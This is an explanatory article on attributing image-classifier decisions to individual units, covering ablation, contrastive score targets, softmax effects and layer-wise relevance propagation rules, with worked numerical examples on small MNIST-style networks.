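# Attributing class decisions to individual units in small convolutional image classifiers

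## What does it mean to hold a unit responsible for a class?

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as each of the ten digits. It computes these scores through several layers of units, each of which combines numbers from the layer below into a new number. Attribution divides a network's output among the things that produced it. Many researchers attribute outputs to pixels and draw the result as a heat map over the image. Others attribute outputs to units, to find out which ones raised the score for "7" on a given image, which ones lowered it, and which ones could be removed without changing the network's answer. A unit's "responsibility" for a class can therefore mean several measurable quantities, which often conflict.

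### From pixels to ten scores

In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained a network that is a convenient size for an example. It takes a 28×28-pixel greyscale image and has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and an output layer of ten units.

Convolution starts from a filter, which in the first layer is a 5×5 grid of weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then slides the filter one pixel along and repeats the sum with the same weights until it has covered the image. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture, call the resulting grid of numbers an activation map. Each of the 64 filters in a layer produces its own map, or channel. For channel *k* at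 position (*i*, *j*), the activation is

$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Bigl(0,\; b_k+\sum_c\sum_{u,v} w_{k,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Bigr)$$

where *x_c* is channel *c* of the layer below (in the first layer, the image itself), *w* holds the filter's weights and *b* is the bias. Taking the maximum with zero is the ReLU step, short for rectified linear unit. It turns every negative sum into zero, so an activation is never negative, whatever the unit's effect on the layers above.

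Max pooling follows each convolution, keeping only the largest activation in each 2×2 block and reducing the map's width and height from 28 to 14, then to 7, then to 3. Each filter in the second and third convolutional layers spans all 64 channels below it and has 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 weights. The third pooling step leaves 64 maps of 3×3, or 576 numbers, and every unit in the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each number. Every unit in the second fully connected layer has a weight for each of the 512 units in the first, and the ten output units combine the second layer's 512 activations into ten class scores, or logits.

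Softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k}}$$

The class probabilities depend only on the differences between the ten scores, because adding the same amount to every score introduces a common factor that cancels in the softmax. A unit that adds one point to every digit's score therefore raises the score for "7" without making the network more likely to answer 7. For this reason, researchers sometimes choose the difference between two class scores, rather than a single score, as the target of an attribution, which is the quantity they divide among the units.

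### The images

Most of the small networks in this literature were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs how LeCun, Cortes and Burges assembled it in the early 1990s. The digits came from a larger American collection, in which Census Bureau employees had written the original training set and high school students the harder test set. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups, scaled each digit to fit a 20×20 box and centred it in a 28×28 image. The standard version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A variant of LeNet-5, a classic convolutional network, classifies about 99.2% of the test images correctly, and the example network of Meyes and colleagues scored 99.0%.

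Each digit has about 1,000 test images, so one image changes the accuracy for that digit by about 0.1 percentage points. Yadav and Bottou put the 95% margin on an error rate near 1% at ±0.2 percentage points. They also show that testing two classifiers on the same images can reveal much smaller differences, with four extra errors in 10,000 sometimes enough to conclude that one is worse. The same paired comparison can be used for a network before and after a unit is removed.

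Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, offered a harder replacement for MNIST in the same format, with 70,000 greyscale pictures from the retailer Zalando's catalogue in ten classes such as trouser, pullover, shirt and ankle boot. The best standard non-convolutional classifier they tried reached 89.7% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 97.8% on MNIST. Meyes and colleagues trained a second copy of their network on Fashion-MNIST and reached 91.2%.

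### What counts as a unit

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes the activations of a convolutional layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and one for the channel. A researcher can study a single cell of the cube (one channel at one position), a whole channel, or all the channels at one position, and each choice gives a different account of the layer.

Here, a unit of a convolutional layer means a channel unless the text names a position. All positions in a channel share one filter, so they respond to the same pattern in different places, and setting that filter's weights and bias to zero silences them all. The same pattern can support different classes depending on its position. For example, a horizontal-stroke filter's response near the top of the image may favour "7", while its response near the bottom favours "2". *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere,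 Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) and *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) both sum the contributions over positions to get one number per channel. The sum is convenient, but opposite contributions cancel, so a channel that adds four points to a class's score at the top of the image and subtracts four at the bottom gets a total of zero. A fully connected neuron needs no such sum because it produces one number for the whole image.

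| Layer of the example network | Units | Positions per unit after pooling | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 64 | 14 × 14 | 12,544 |
| Second convolutional | 64 | 7 × 7 | 3,136 |
| Third convolutional | 64 | 3 × 3 | 576 |
| First fully connected | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| Second fully connected | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| Output | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The hidden layers therefore have 17,280 activations but only 1,216 units. Meyes and colleagues use both counts. They plot all 17,280 activations as "neurons", but in the convolutional layers they remove whole filters. They also describe one removal as removing 5×5 neurons, although 5×5 is the size of the filter, not the number of activations it produces.

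### Active, selective, contributing, needed

Four properties of a unit are easy to confuse. Its activation is the number it outputs for an image. Its class selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the others, on average over many images. Its contribution is the signed share of a target that an attribution method assigns to it. Its ablation effect is what changes when a researcher replaces its activation with a fixed value, usually zero or its mean activation.

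An invented case shows how far they can diverge. Suppose the example network receives a handwritten 7 and gives "7" a score of 12, "1" a score of 7 and every other digit less than 5. Each unit in the last hidden layer adds to each class score its activation times a weight for that class, and ablating a unit here means setting its activation to zero. Five of these units behave as follows.

| Unit | Activation on this 7 | Average on 7s / other digits | Added to score for "7" | Added to score for "1" | Answer without it |
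|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 / 6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 2 / 1.5 | +3 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 2 / 1.5 | +3 | 0 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 1 / 0 | +0.1 | 0 | 7 |
| E | 4 | 4 / 3.5 | 0 | −6 | 1 |

Unit A is the most active but doesn't affect the answer, because it raises the scores for "7" and "1" equally. D responds only to 7s but adds almost nothing to the score for "7". B and C contribute the most to that score, but removing either one only lowers it to 9, and the network still answers 7. Removing both lowers it to 6, and the answer becomes 1. E contributes nothing to the score for "7", but it is the only unit whose removal alone changes the answer, because the score for "1" rises to 13 without it. If the target were the difference between the two scores, E would make the largest contribution, at six points.

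Real networks show the same kinds of disagreement, though the evidence varies in quality. On Fashion-MNIST, Meyes and colleagues coloured a map of all the neurons by activation, then by selectivity, then by the effect of removal, and different regions stood out each time. They compared the maps by eye, and the activations came from one example image, while the removal effects were averaged over a whole class. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied GoogLeNet, a much larger network trained on the thousand-class photograph collection ImageNet. Over 100 images, they found a correlation of 0.07 between a filter's activation and the drop in the top class score after its removal. They tested only about ten top-ranked filters per image, so the figure may not hold for a whole layer.

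The gap arises partly because a unit's effect can be negative even though its ReLU activation cannot. Melander and colleagues note that in ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, a highly active unit may lower the output. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network to predict a chaotic time series and found a node whose activity barely changed but whose contribution to the output was large, because later stages of the network amplified it. Their network was not an image classifier, but the same mechanism can operate in any hidden layer, since it requires only that later stages transform what a unit sends them.

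### One image or a whole class

"Unit B helped make this image a 7" and "unit B matters for 7s" are separate claims. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) measure a unit's influence on a chosen target over a chosen set of images. The set may be a single image, all the images of one class or the entire dataset. The target may be, for example, the score for "sports car" or that score minus the score for "convertible". In their example, the "sports car" score brought out wheels and bodywork that both kinds of car share, while the difference between the scores brought out the car's hard roof.

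Class-level attribution is usually an average over single images, so it can hide effects that cancel out. For example, some people write 7 with a bar through the stem. A unit that detects the bar might add two points to the score for 7 on those images and subtract two on plain 7s, through some other feature it also detects. Its class average would then be near zero even though it affected the score on every image.

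Leino and colleagues tested whether the units that matter for a class also matter for its individual images, using five randomly chosen classes in VGG16, a large ImageNet network. They switched off units in the lowest fully connected layer in order of influence, once with an order computed for each image and once with a single order for the class. The class score fell almost equally fast both ways. When they did the same with pixels, the class-wide order was much worse at lowering the score. So in that layer of VGG16, the units that mattered for a class were largely the ones that mattered for its individual images. Earlier layers, whose units respond to simpler patterns, could well behave differently.

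### Credit and counterfactuals

A contribution also differs in kind from an ablation effect. A contribution is a share of what happened, while an ablation effect is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates the difference with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was needed, so removing voters one at a time shows no effect for any of them. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes was needed.

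Their remedy is a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that must change to make a given vote decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) assigns 1/6 to each voter at 11–0, since five other votes must change first, and 1 to each winning voter at 6–5. These values are graded counterfactuals and do not divide credit for the victory, since at 6–5 they sum to six. Dividing credit equally would give each supporter 1/11 at 11–0 and 1/6 at 6–5.

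Many attribution methods are designed so that the contributions of a layer's units add up to the target, or to its change from some reference state. This property is called conservation or completeness. Fakhar and colleagues compare it to three friends splitting a thirty-dollar bill with nothing left over. Their method, the Shapley value from game theory, calculates each unit's share from counterfactuals, by adding the unit to every possible grouping of the others and averaging the change. If either of two units is enough for the correct answer, as with B and C above, whichever is added first makes the whole difference and the second makes none, so each receives half. Removing either one alone would show an effect of zero. Both figures are correct, but the zero is the one to use when deciding whether the network can do without a unit, and the half when describing how the network reached its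 answer.

### What small networks are good for

In the example network, a researcher can remove each of the 1,216 hidden units in turn and run the whole test set each time. Removing every pair of units would take many more runs, 130,816 for the last hidden layer alone and 738,720 for all the hidden layers together, but this is still feasible. Meyes and colleagues did all their computing on a single consumer machine.

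Removing units in pairs is worth the extra work because it can reveal interactions that single removals cannot. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) removed each node and each connection, one at a time, from a tiny network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing one particular node, with all eleven of its connections, did almost no damage, but removing only that node's connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. When they removed elements in many combinations and computed Shapley values, the same node ranked as the most important in the network. They also found a handful of pairs in which a second removal restored play that the first had disrupted. Testing every combination was impractical even for this network, since the number of subsets doubles with each added unit, so they tested a sample.

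Network size is less of an obstacle to scoring units than it used to be. In 2018 Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their removal test to 100 images because their computation scaled badly. Melander and colleagues scored the channels of selected blocks of ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Small networks still have the advantage of allowing exhaustive removal and having few enough units for a person to look through. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes even the hundreds of channels in a GoogLeNet layer as potentially overwhelming for a reader.

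Results on digits do not automatically carry over to large networks. An MNIST image has no background, colour or clutter, and its one object is always centred, so a digit network does not need filters like those Dhamdhere and colleagues found in GoogLeNet for glare and red regions, which served many classes at once. Depth also matters. In ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues found that contributions concentrate in fewer channels towards the output, and that a channel's positive and negative contributions are closely matched in early layers but less so in later ones. Three convolutional layers are too few to establish such a trend.

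The amount of redundancy varies between networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues could change GoogLeNet's answer by removing fewer than four well-chosen filters on average, while a convolutional network that judged the sentiment of written reviews relied on many. Large vision systems are now mostly transformers, which do not use sliding filters. Li and colleagues date this shift to 2021.

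## How much does each unit in the last hidden layer add to a digit's score?

A researcher can divide a class score exactly among the units of the last hidden layer, because an output unit only adds up weighted activations and a bias, with no ReLU step afterwards. For digit *c*,

$$s_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{kc}\,a_k$$

where *a_k* is the activation of unit *k* and *w_kc* is the weight from that unit to the digit. The product *w_kc a_k* is the unit's contribution to the score. It is also the amount by which the score falls when a researcher sets the unit's activation to zero, and removing several units lowers the score by the sum of their contributions. In earlier layers the contribution and the fall can differ, because ReLU steps lie between the unit and the score.

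The formula also covers convolutional networks without a fully connected hidden layer. Many of these average each channel of the last convolutional layer over its positions and pass the averages directly to the output units. A class score is then a weighted sum of the channel averages plus a bias (Oh and Noh, *Beyond Softmax*, 2025), so each channel contributes exactly its average times its weight.

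A hidden unit's contribution to a digit's score is its activation multiplied by its weight to that digit. ml4a's *Looking inside neural nets* shows the weights from ten hidden units to each digit in a fully connected MNIST network, where hidden units that respond to ink around the rim of the image have higher weights to "0". *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) lists the hidden units of a small digit classifier in a similar way. Units 6 and 8 have positive weights to "0", while units 4 and 5 have negative ones. These weights describe the effect each unit would have if it were active. If unit 6 outputs zero on an image, it adds nothing to the score for "0", however large its weight. When a unit in this layer is active, its contribution has the same sign as its weight, because a ReLU activation is never negative. In earlier layers the two signs can differ because, as Melander and colleagues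 point out, the sign of a contribution there reflects the unit's net effect on the output.

### A 4 that is nearly a 9

Suppose the last hidden layer has three units and only "4" and "9" are serious candidates for an image.

| | Activation | Weight to "4" | Weight to "9" | Added to "4" | Added to "9" | Added to "4" minus "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
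| Unit 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Unit 3 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Bias | | | | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Total | | | | 2.5 | 2.1 | +0.4 |

The network classifies the image as a 4. Unit 1 adds the most to the score for 4, but removing it leaves scores of 0.5 for 4 and 0.3 for 9, so the classification doesn't change. Unit 3 adds less than a third as much, but removing it leaves 1.9 for 4 and 2.4 for 9, so the classification changes to 9. This is because removing unit 1 reduces the 0.4 margin between the two scores by only 0.2, while removing unit 3 reduces it by 0.9 (last column).

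If there are only two candidate digits, removing a unit changes the answer exactly when the unit's contribution to the difference between their scores is larger than the margin. A researcher working with all ten digits has to check this for each of the nine other digits, because removing the unit may help one of them more than it helps the runner-up.

The bias also matters, because without it both scores would be 2.1. The 0.4 is the same for every image and does not depend on any of the three units, so it needs its own row. Spreading it over the units would keep the total correct but misstate their contributions. Biases in earlier layers are harder to separate out because they are already mixed into the activations.

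Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, studied ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and found that some classes share evidence. They divided the difference between two class scores among ten "concepts", each a weighted combination of activations near the output, and then split each concept's share into its effects on the two scores. The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and several important concepts for that pair raised both scores, so their effects on the difference partly cancelled. It confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and more of the concepts for that pair raised the beagle score while barely affecting the ridgeback score.

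### One score or a difference?

Another weakness of using a single score as the target is that a unit's contribution to it can change in size, and even in sign, without affecting the classifier's probabilities. For example, subtracting 2 from unit 1's weight to every digit changes its contribution to "4" from +2 to −2. Every digit's score falls by 4, so the probabilities stay the same, as does the +0.2 that the unit adds to the difference between "4" and "9". In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang used this kind of change as a sanity check and concluded that explanations of a single class score fail it.

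Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the slope of the usual training loss with respect to each class score. It equals the digit's probability, minus one if the digit is the correct answer. These slopes sum to zero over the ten digits, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of a unit's ten outgoing weights. That average keeps its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. Part of every unit's contribution to a single score is therefore left over from before training. Lerma and Lucas also note that two training runs could produce networks that behave identically near an image but differ in which of two units matters more to a score.

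Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, generalise the point by showing that adding the same function of the image to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. They call individual scores "meaningless on their own". But they also suggest that maps based on single scores often look sensible because the score for a class may partly reflect how typical the image is of that class. They tested this with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. Training the network to make its scores reflect typicality better improved the maps, which supports the idea. So a single score may still be a reasonable target for asking what makes an image look like a 4, but it is a poor one for asking why the network chose 4 over 9.

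The difference between two digits' scores is the natural quantity to attribute when explaining why the classifier chose one over the other. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) subtracts one class's weights from the other's, which gives a single set of weights for comparing the two. For a classifier with only two classes, Wang and Wang prove that training one output unit with a sigmoid, a function that turns one score into a probability, is equivalent to learning this difference directly.

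In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) propose another correction, subtracting a unit's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each one. This also removes any part that is common to every score. But it weights every rival class equally, so for the image above, the low-scoring "0" would count as much as the "9", which came close to the top score. The correction has almost no effect when there are many classes. On a set of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that heat maps made by a similar averaging method looked almost the same as single-score maps.

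Oh and Noh instead train a second set of output units, each of which decides separately whether the image belongs to its class. They tested heat maps by masking an image according to the map and measuring the loss of confidence. With the simplest type of map, the average loss on a dataset of car models fell from 48.9% to 3.8% for ResNet-50 but rose from 31.5% to 43.6% for VGG16. The contributions also now belong to the new output units, although the original ones still choose the answer.

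The choice of target has measurable effects. Wang and Wang calculated how each pixel affected a target in nine ImageNet networks, then changed the pixels slightly in the direction that should raise it. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. Changes based on a single score raised that score, while changes based on the difference from the strongest rival raised the probability and the accuracy. The reproduction found an error in one of the original equations and a step size three times the reported one, but the pattern held. Both experiments changed the input pixels of large networks rather than units in digit networks, but the argument for a contrastive target still applies because it concerns only the output units and softmax, which digit networks also have.

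### How rival digits affect a probability

The third possible target is the probability of "4", which depends on all ten output units. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) describes the final softmax as a mechanism by which one class inhibits another. Conversely, low scores for the other digits can produce a high probability for "4", which is why *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) warns that a high probability does not imply a high class score.

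Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, give the size of each output unit's effect. If *p_t* is the probability of the target digit and *p_r* that of a rival,

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial s_t}=p_t(1-p_t),\qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial s_r}=-p_t\,p_r$$

A class-contrastive version of LRP uses these slopes as its starting values. If the example had a third candidate, a "7" with a score of 1.0 that comes entirely from unit 1, the probabilities would be about 53% for "4", 35% for "9" and 12% for "7". A small rise in the score for "4" would then increase the probability of "4" at a rate of 0.25 per point. A small rise in the score for "9" would lower it at a rate of 0.19 per point, compared with only 0.06 for "7", because "9" is the more probable rival.

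The *weighted contrast* of Wang and Wang applies the same principle to contributions. It takes a unit's contribution to the target score and subtracts a weighted average of its contributions to the rival classes' scores. It weights each rival class by its share of the remaining probability. In the example, "9" gets a weight of three quarters and "7" a quarter, so the result for unit 1 is 2.0 − (0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 1.0) = 0.4.

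| Target | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "4" | +2.0 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| "4" minus "9" | +0.2 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Weighted contrast with "9" and "7" | +0.4 | −0.95 | +0.83 |
| Probability of "4" (activation × slope) | +0.10 | −0.24 | +0.21 |

Unit 1 scores higher in the weighted contrast than in the difference from "9" because it separates "4" from "7" more clearly than from "9". The last two rows differ only by a constant factor, *p_t*(1 − *p_t*), which is 0.25 here. Wang and Wang prove that this relationship holds for gradient methods in general.

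When the network assigns a digit a probability of 99.9%, the factor is only 0.001, so every unit appears to contribute almost nothing on the clearest digits. Measuring the change in probability from a reference point doesn't fully solve the problem. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid output that depends on the sum of two inputs, with zero as the reference for both. If one input is 50 and the other is zero, the first receives a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each receives only 0.25, because the output can't rise any further and the two inputs split the same 0.5. They therefore prefer to explain the score before the final function.

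Lerma and Lucas generally recommend probabilities, except for methods that use only the slope at the image itself. The weighted contrast avoids the shrinking factor because it gives the slopes of the target's log-odds, log(*p_t*/(1 − *p_t*)). The log-odds keep changing with the scores even when the probability is close to one.

### A sparse network that rules digits out

Negative contributions and biases can account for much of a decision. The blog post *Sparsity and interpretability* describes an MNIST network with two fully connected hidden layers of 32 units each and no convolution. It has 26,432 weights and classifies over 95% of the test images correctly. The experimenters pruned it by deleting most of the weights, resetting the rest to their starting values and training again. Pruning every layer left 539 weights and an accuracy of 90.5%, but the remaining connections were still hard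 to follow. Pruning only the two later layers gave an accuracy of 93.5% and let them draw everything that fed into each digit's score in one diagram.

A reader who commented on the post noticed that the network seemed to identify most digits by eliminating the others. For example, two of the first-layer patterns acted as "not-a-0" detectors, responding to ink in the centre of the image, near the corners or at the extreme edges. Two others counted against "1" when there was ink near the bottom edge. The reader attributed this to MNIST centring each digit by its centre of mass, which means the stem of a top-heavy 7 can reach lower in the frame than a 1 can. The output for "7" was an exception, since it depended mostly on the top of the image being blank. One person's observations from a diagram don't establish how common this elimination is in digit networks, let alone convolutional ones.

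The score for "2" was −2.39 on every image, so the network classified an image as 2 whenever the other nine scores were all below −2.39. Since nothing in the image affects the score for "2", it must come entirely from biases. Attributing this score to the hidden units would not show how the network recognises a 2, and showing only positive contributions would leave out the evidence against the other digits. Attributing the "2" score minus the "0" score does show the evidence against "0".

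Any digit classifier can be rewritten so that one digit's score is constant. Subtracting the score for "2" from all ten scores, for example, fixes "2" at zero and leaves every probability unchanged. A single unit's weights can be shifted in the same way. If a unit has a weight of −1 to "0" and zero to the other digits, adding 1 to all ten weights gives zero to "0" and +1 to each of the other nine, with the same effect on the probabilities. The signs of the last-layer weights therefore don't show whether a unit rules out "0" or supports every other digit. The images that activate the unit, and its effect on the difference between any two digits' scores, are the same either way.

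## How is a class score passed back to units in earlier layers?

A unit in the last hidden layer has its own weight to each digit, so its contribution to a digit's score is its activation times that weight. A unit in an earlier layer affects the score only through the units above it, some of which are inactive on any given image and pass nothing on. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed a method for this, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*. LRP splits one class score among the units of the last hidden layer, splits each of those shares among the units of the layer below, and continues down to the pixels. The amount a unit receives is its relevance. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes LRP as an extension of an earlier "contribution-propagation" algorithm.

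### The algorithm

The researcher runs the network on an image and records every activation. The output unit for the chosen digit starts with a relevance equal to its score, and the other nine start with zero. Two steps then repeat for each layer, from the output back toward the input.

First, each upper unit *j* divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added to its sum. Lower unit *i* added its activation times the connecting weight, so its share is

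$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,\qquad z_j=b_j+\sum_h a_h w_{hj}$$

Second, each lower unit adds up its shares from all the units it feeds:

$$R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

In the last hidden layer, this gives *a_i w_ic*, the same contribution as in the previous section, because the chosen output unit's relevance equals its own sum and the two cancel.

If the network has no biases, each unit's shares add up to its relevance, and every layer has the same total:

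$$s_c=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{last hidden layer}}R_k=\dots=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{first hidden layer}}R_i=\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{pixels}}R_p$$

This is the conservation property mentioned earlier. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) compares it to Kirchhoff's first law, under which the electric current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

Any class's score can be passed back, not only the highest. Bach and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 400 units on MNIST, gave it a handwritten 2, and passed back the scores for "2" and "6" separately. The lower part of the 2 received positive relevance for both digits, but for "6" the upper arc, which a 6 doesn't have, received enough negative relevance to outweigh the positive relevance of the lower part. A researcher can also subtract one set of relevances from the other. Each share is proportional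 to the relevance above it, so the differences divide up the gap between the two scores.

### How the rule changes a unit's sign

Many ways of dividing a score satisfy conservation, so the choice of rule matters. Suppose an upper unit U has relevance 0.6 and no bias, and receives input from two lower units, P (activation 1, weight −1) and Q (activation 2, weight 2). P adds −1 to U's sum and Q adds 4, for a total of 3. The formula above, called the basic rule or LRP-0, assigns −1/3 of U's relevance (−0.2) to P and 4/3 (0.8) to Q.

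Dividing in proportion to absolute size would give P 0.12 and Q 0.48, which also sum to 0.6. Bach and colleagues present a similar scheme as a cautionary example. Dividing this way gives every input the same sign as the output, which hides that P pushed U down.

The basic rule has a weakness of its own. If P had added −3.9, U's sum would be 0.1 and the same relevance of 0.6 would split into −23.4 and +24. The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

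$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The drawback of the epsilon rule is that it loses some relevance. With ε = 0.3, P and Q receive about −0.18 and 0.73, and the remaining 0.05 disappears. The fraction lost depends on the size of the unit's sum. It is about 9% here but 23% for a unit whose sum is 1. As *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) points out, the rule therefore doesn't keep a constant fraction of the relevance, so multiplying a whole layer by one number can't restore each unit's loss.

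The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative inputs separately:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hj})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hj})^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

The plus sign keeps positive products and sets the others to zero, and the minus sign does the reverse. The 2015 papers write the formula with a plus between the two terms and require α + β = 1, so their β = −1 is the same setting as β = 1 here. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, which ignores every negative input. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), the z⁺ rule and excitation backprop also use this formula.

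The gamma rule, a later compromise, keeps negative inputs but gives extra weight to positive ones. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) writes it by replacing each weight *w* in the basic rule with *w* + γ max(*w*, 0). As γ grows, the result approaches the positive-only rule.

| Rule | Share for P | Share for Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −0.20 | +0.80 | 0.60 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.3 | −0.18 | +0.73 | 0.55 |
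| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | −0.15 | +0.75 | 0.60 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | −0.60 | +1.20 | 0.60 |
| Positive-only, α = 1, β = 0 | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

Every rule makes Q count in favour of the class. P counts slightly against it, strongly against it or not at all.

When P feeds more than one upper unit, the sign of its relevance can depend on the rule. Suppose P and Q also feed a unit V, with weights of 3 and −1, so V's activation is 3 − 2 = 1. If the class score is 0.2 times U plus 0.2 times V, the score is 0.8, U has a relevance of 0.6 and V has 0.2. Summed over U and V, P's relevance is +0.4 under the basic rule, +0.2 under the positive-only rule, and −0.2 under the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Removing P raises U from 3 to 4 and lowers V from 1 to zero, so the score stays at 0.8 and P's ablation effect is zero.

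The rules also differ on units whose effects cancel. A lower unit with weights of 1 to U and −1 to V doesn't affect the score as long as both U and V stay active. The basic rule gives it zero relevance, but the positive-only rule gives it part of U's relevance and nothing from V to offset it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the related point that inputs that never affect the output can still receive relevance under some LRP rules.

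Negative relevance can also grow with depth for reasons that have little to do with the network. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, calculate upper limits on relevance under the alpha-beta rule. With β = 1, the positive relevance in a layer can total at most 2 times the starting score one layer down, 8 times two layers down and 32 times three layers down. The limits for negative relevance are 1, 4 and 16 times. Real networks may stay far below these limits, but a large negative total in an early layer does not by itself show that the image contains strong evidence against the class. With β = 0, there is no negative relevance if the starting relevance is positive.

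The alpha-beta rule has another problem when all of a unit's inputs are positive. The second fraction is then 0/0, and software that treats it as zero passes back α times the unit's relevance, which is double the right amount when α = 2.

### Convolution, ReLU and pooling

The same rule applies to convolutional layers, because each activation in a map is also a weighted sum. In the example network of Meyes and colleagues, an activation in the second convolutional layer divides its relevance among the 1,600 activations under its filter. Except near the edges, each activation below receives shares from 1,600 activations above, at 25 positions in each of 64 channels. Adding up a channel's relevance over its positions gives one score for the unit, though positive and negative values can again cancel.

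Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) pass relevance through ReLU steps unchanged in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Inactive units have no relevance to pass on, because their activation of zero makes all their shares zero.

Two ways of passing relevance back through max pooling are common. Suppose a 2×2 block contains the activations 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the network keeps the 3. Samek and colleagues send all the relevance back to the position of the 3. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016) treats the block as if the network had averaged it, which sends three quarters of the relevance to the 3 and one quarter to the 1. The channel's total is the same either way, because pooling combines positions within a single channel. But the relevance is passed back from different positions, which can change the scores of units in earlier layers.

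Many larger networks also have batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers. In their book chapter on LRP, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues fold this rescaling into the neighbouring layer's weights before computing scores. Pixels need their own rules because, unlike ReLU activations, they can be negative. A researcher who only wants scores for units can stop one layer before the pixels.

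Montavon shows that this takes little code. The example is a fully connected MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and a 1.6% error rate. Each layer needs four operations: computing the upper units' sums, dividing each upper unit's relevance by its sum, carrying the results back through the weights, and multiplying by the lower units' activations. For convolutional layers, the tutorial uses the software's built-in gradient function for the third operation.

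### Why the basic rule equals activation times gradient

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives exactly the same result as multiplying each unit's activation by the gradient (the slope of the class score with respect to that activation).

To see this, divide each unit's relevance by its activation. An active unit's activation equals its sum *z_j*, because there is no bias and ReLU leaves positive sums alone. The basic rule then becomes

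$$\frac{R_i}{a_i}=\sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,\frac{R_j}{a_j}$$

The chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the score in the same form:

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_i}=\sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_j}$$

The two quantities also start from the same value. The chosen output unit's relevance is its own score, so the ratio there is 1, and the slope of a score with respect to itself is also 1. They must therefore agree in every layer below, which gives

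$$R_i=a_i\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_i}$$

For an inactive unit, both sides are zero. The result still holds with max pooling if all the relevance goes to the largest activation, since the gradient also goes only there.

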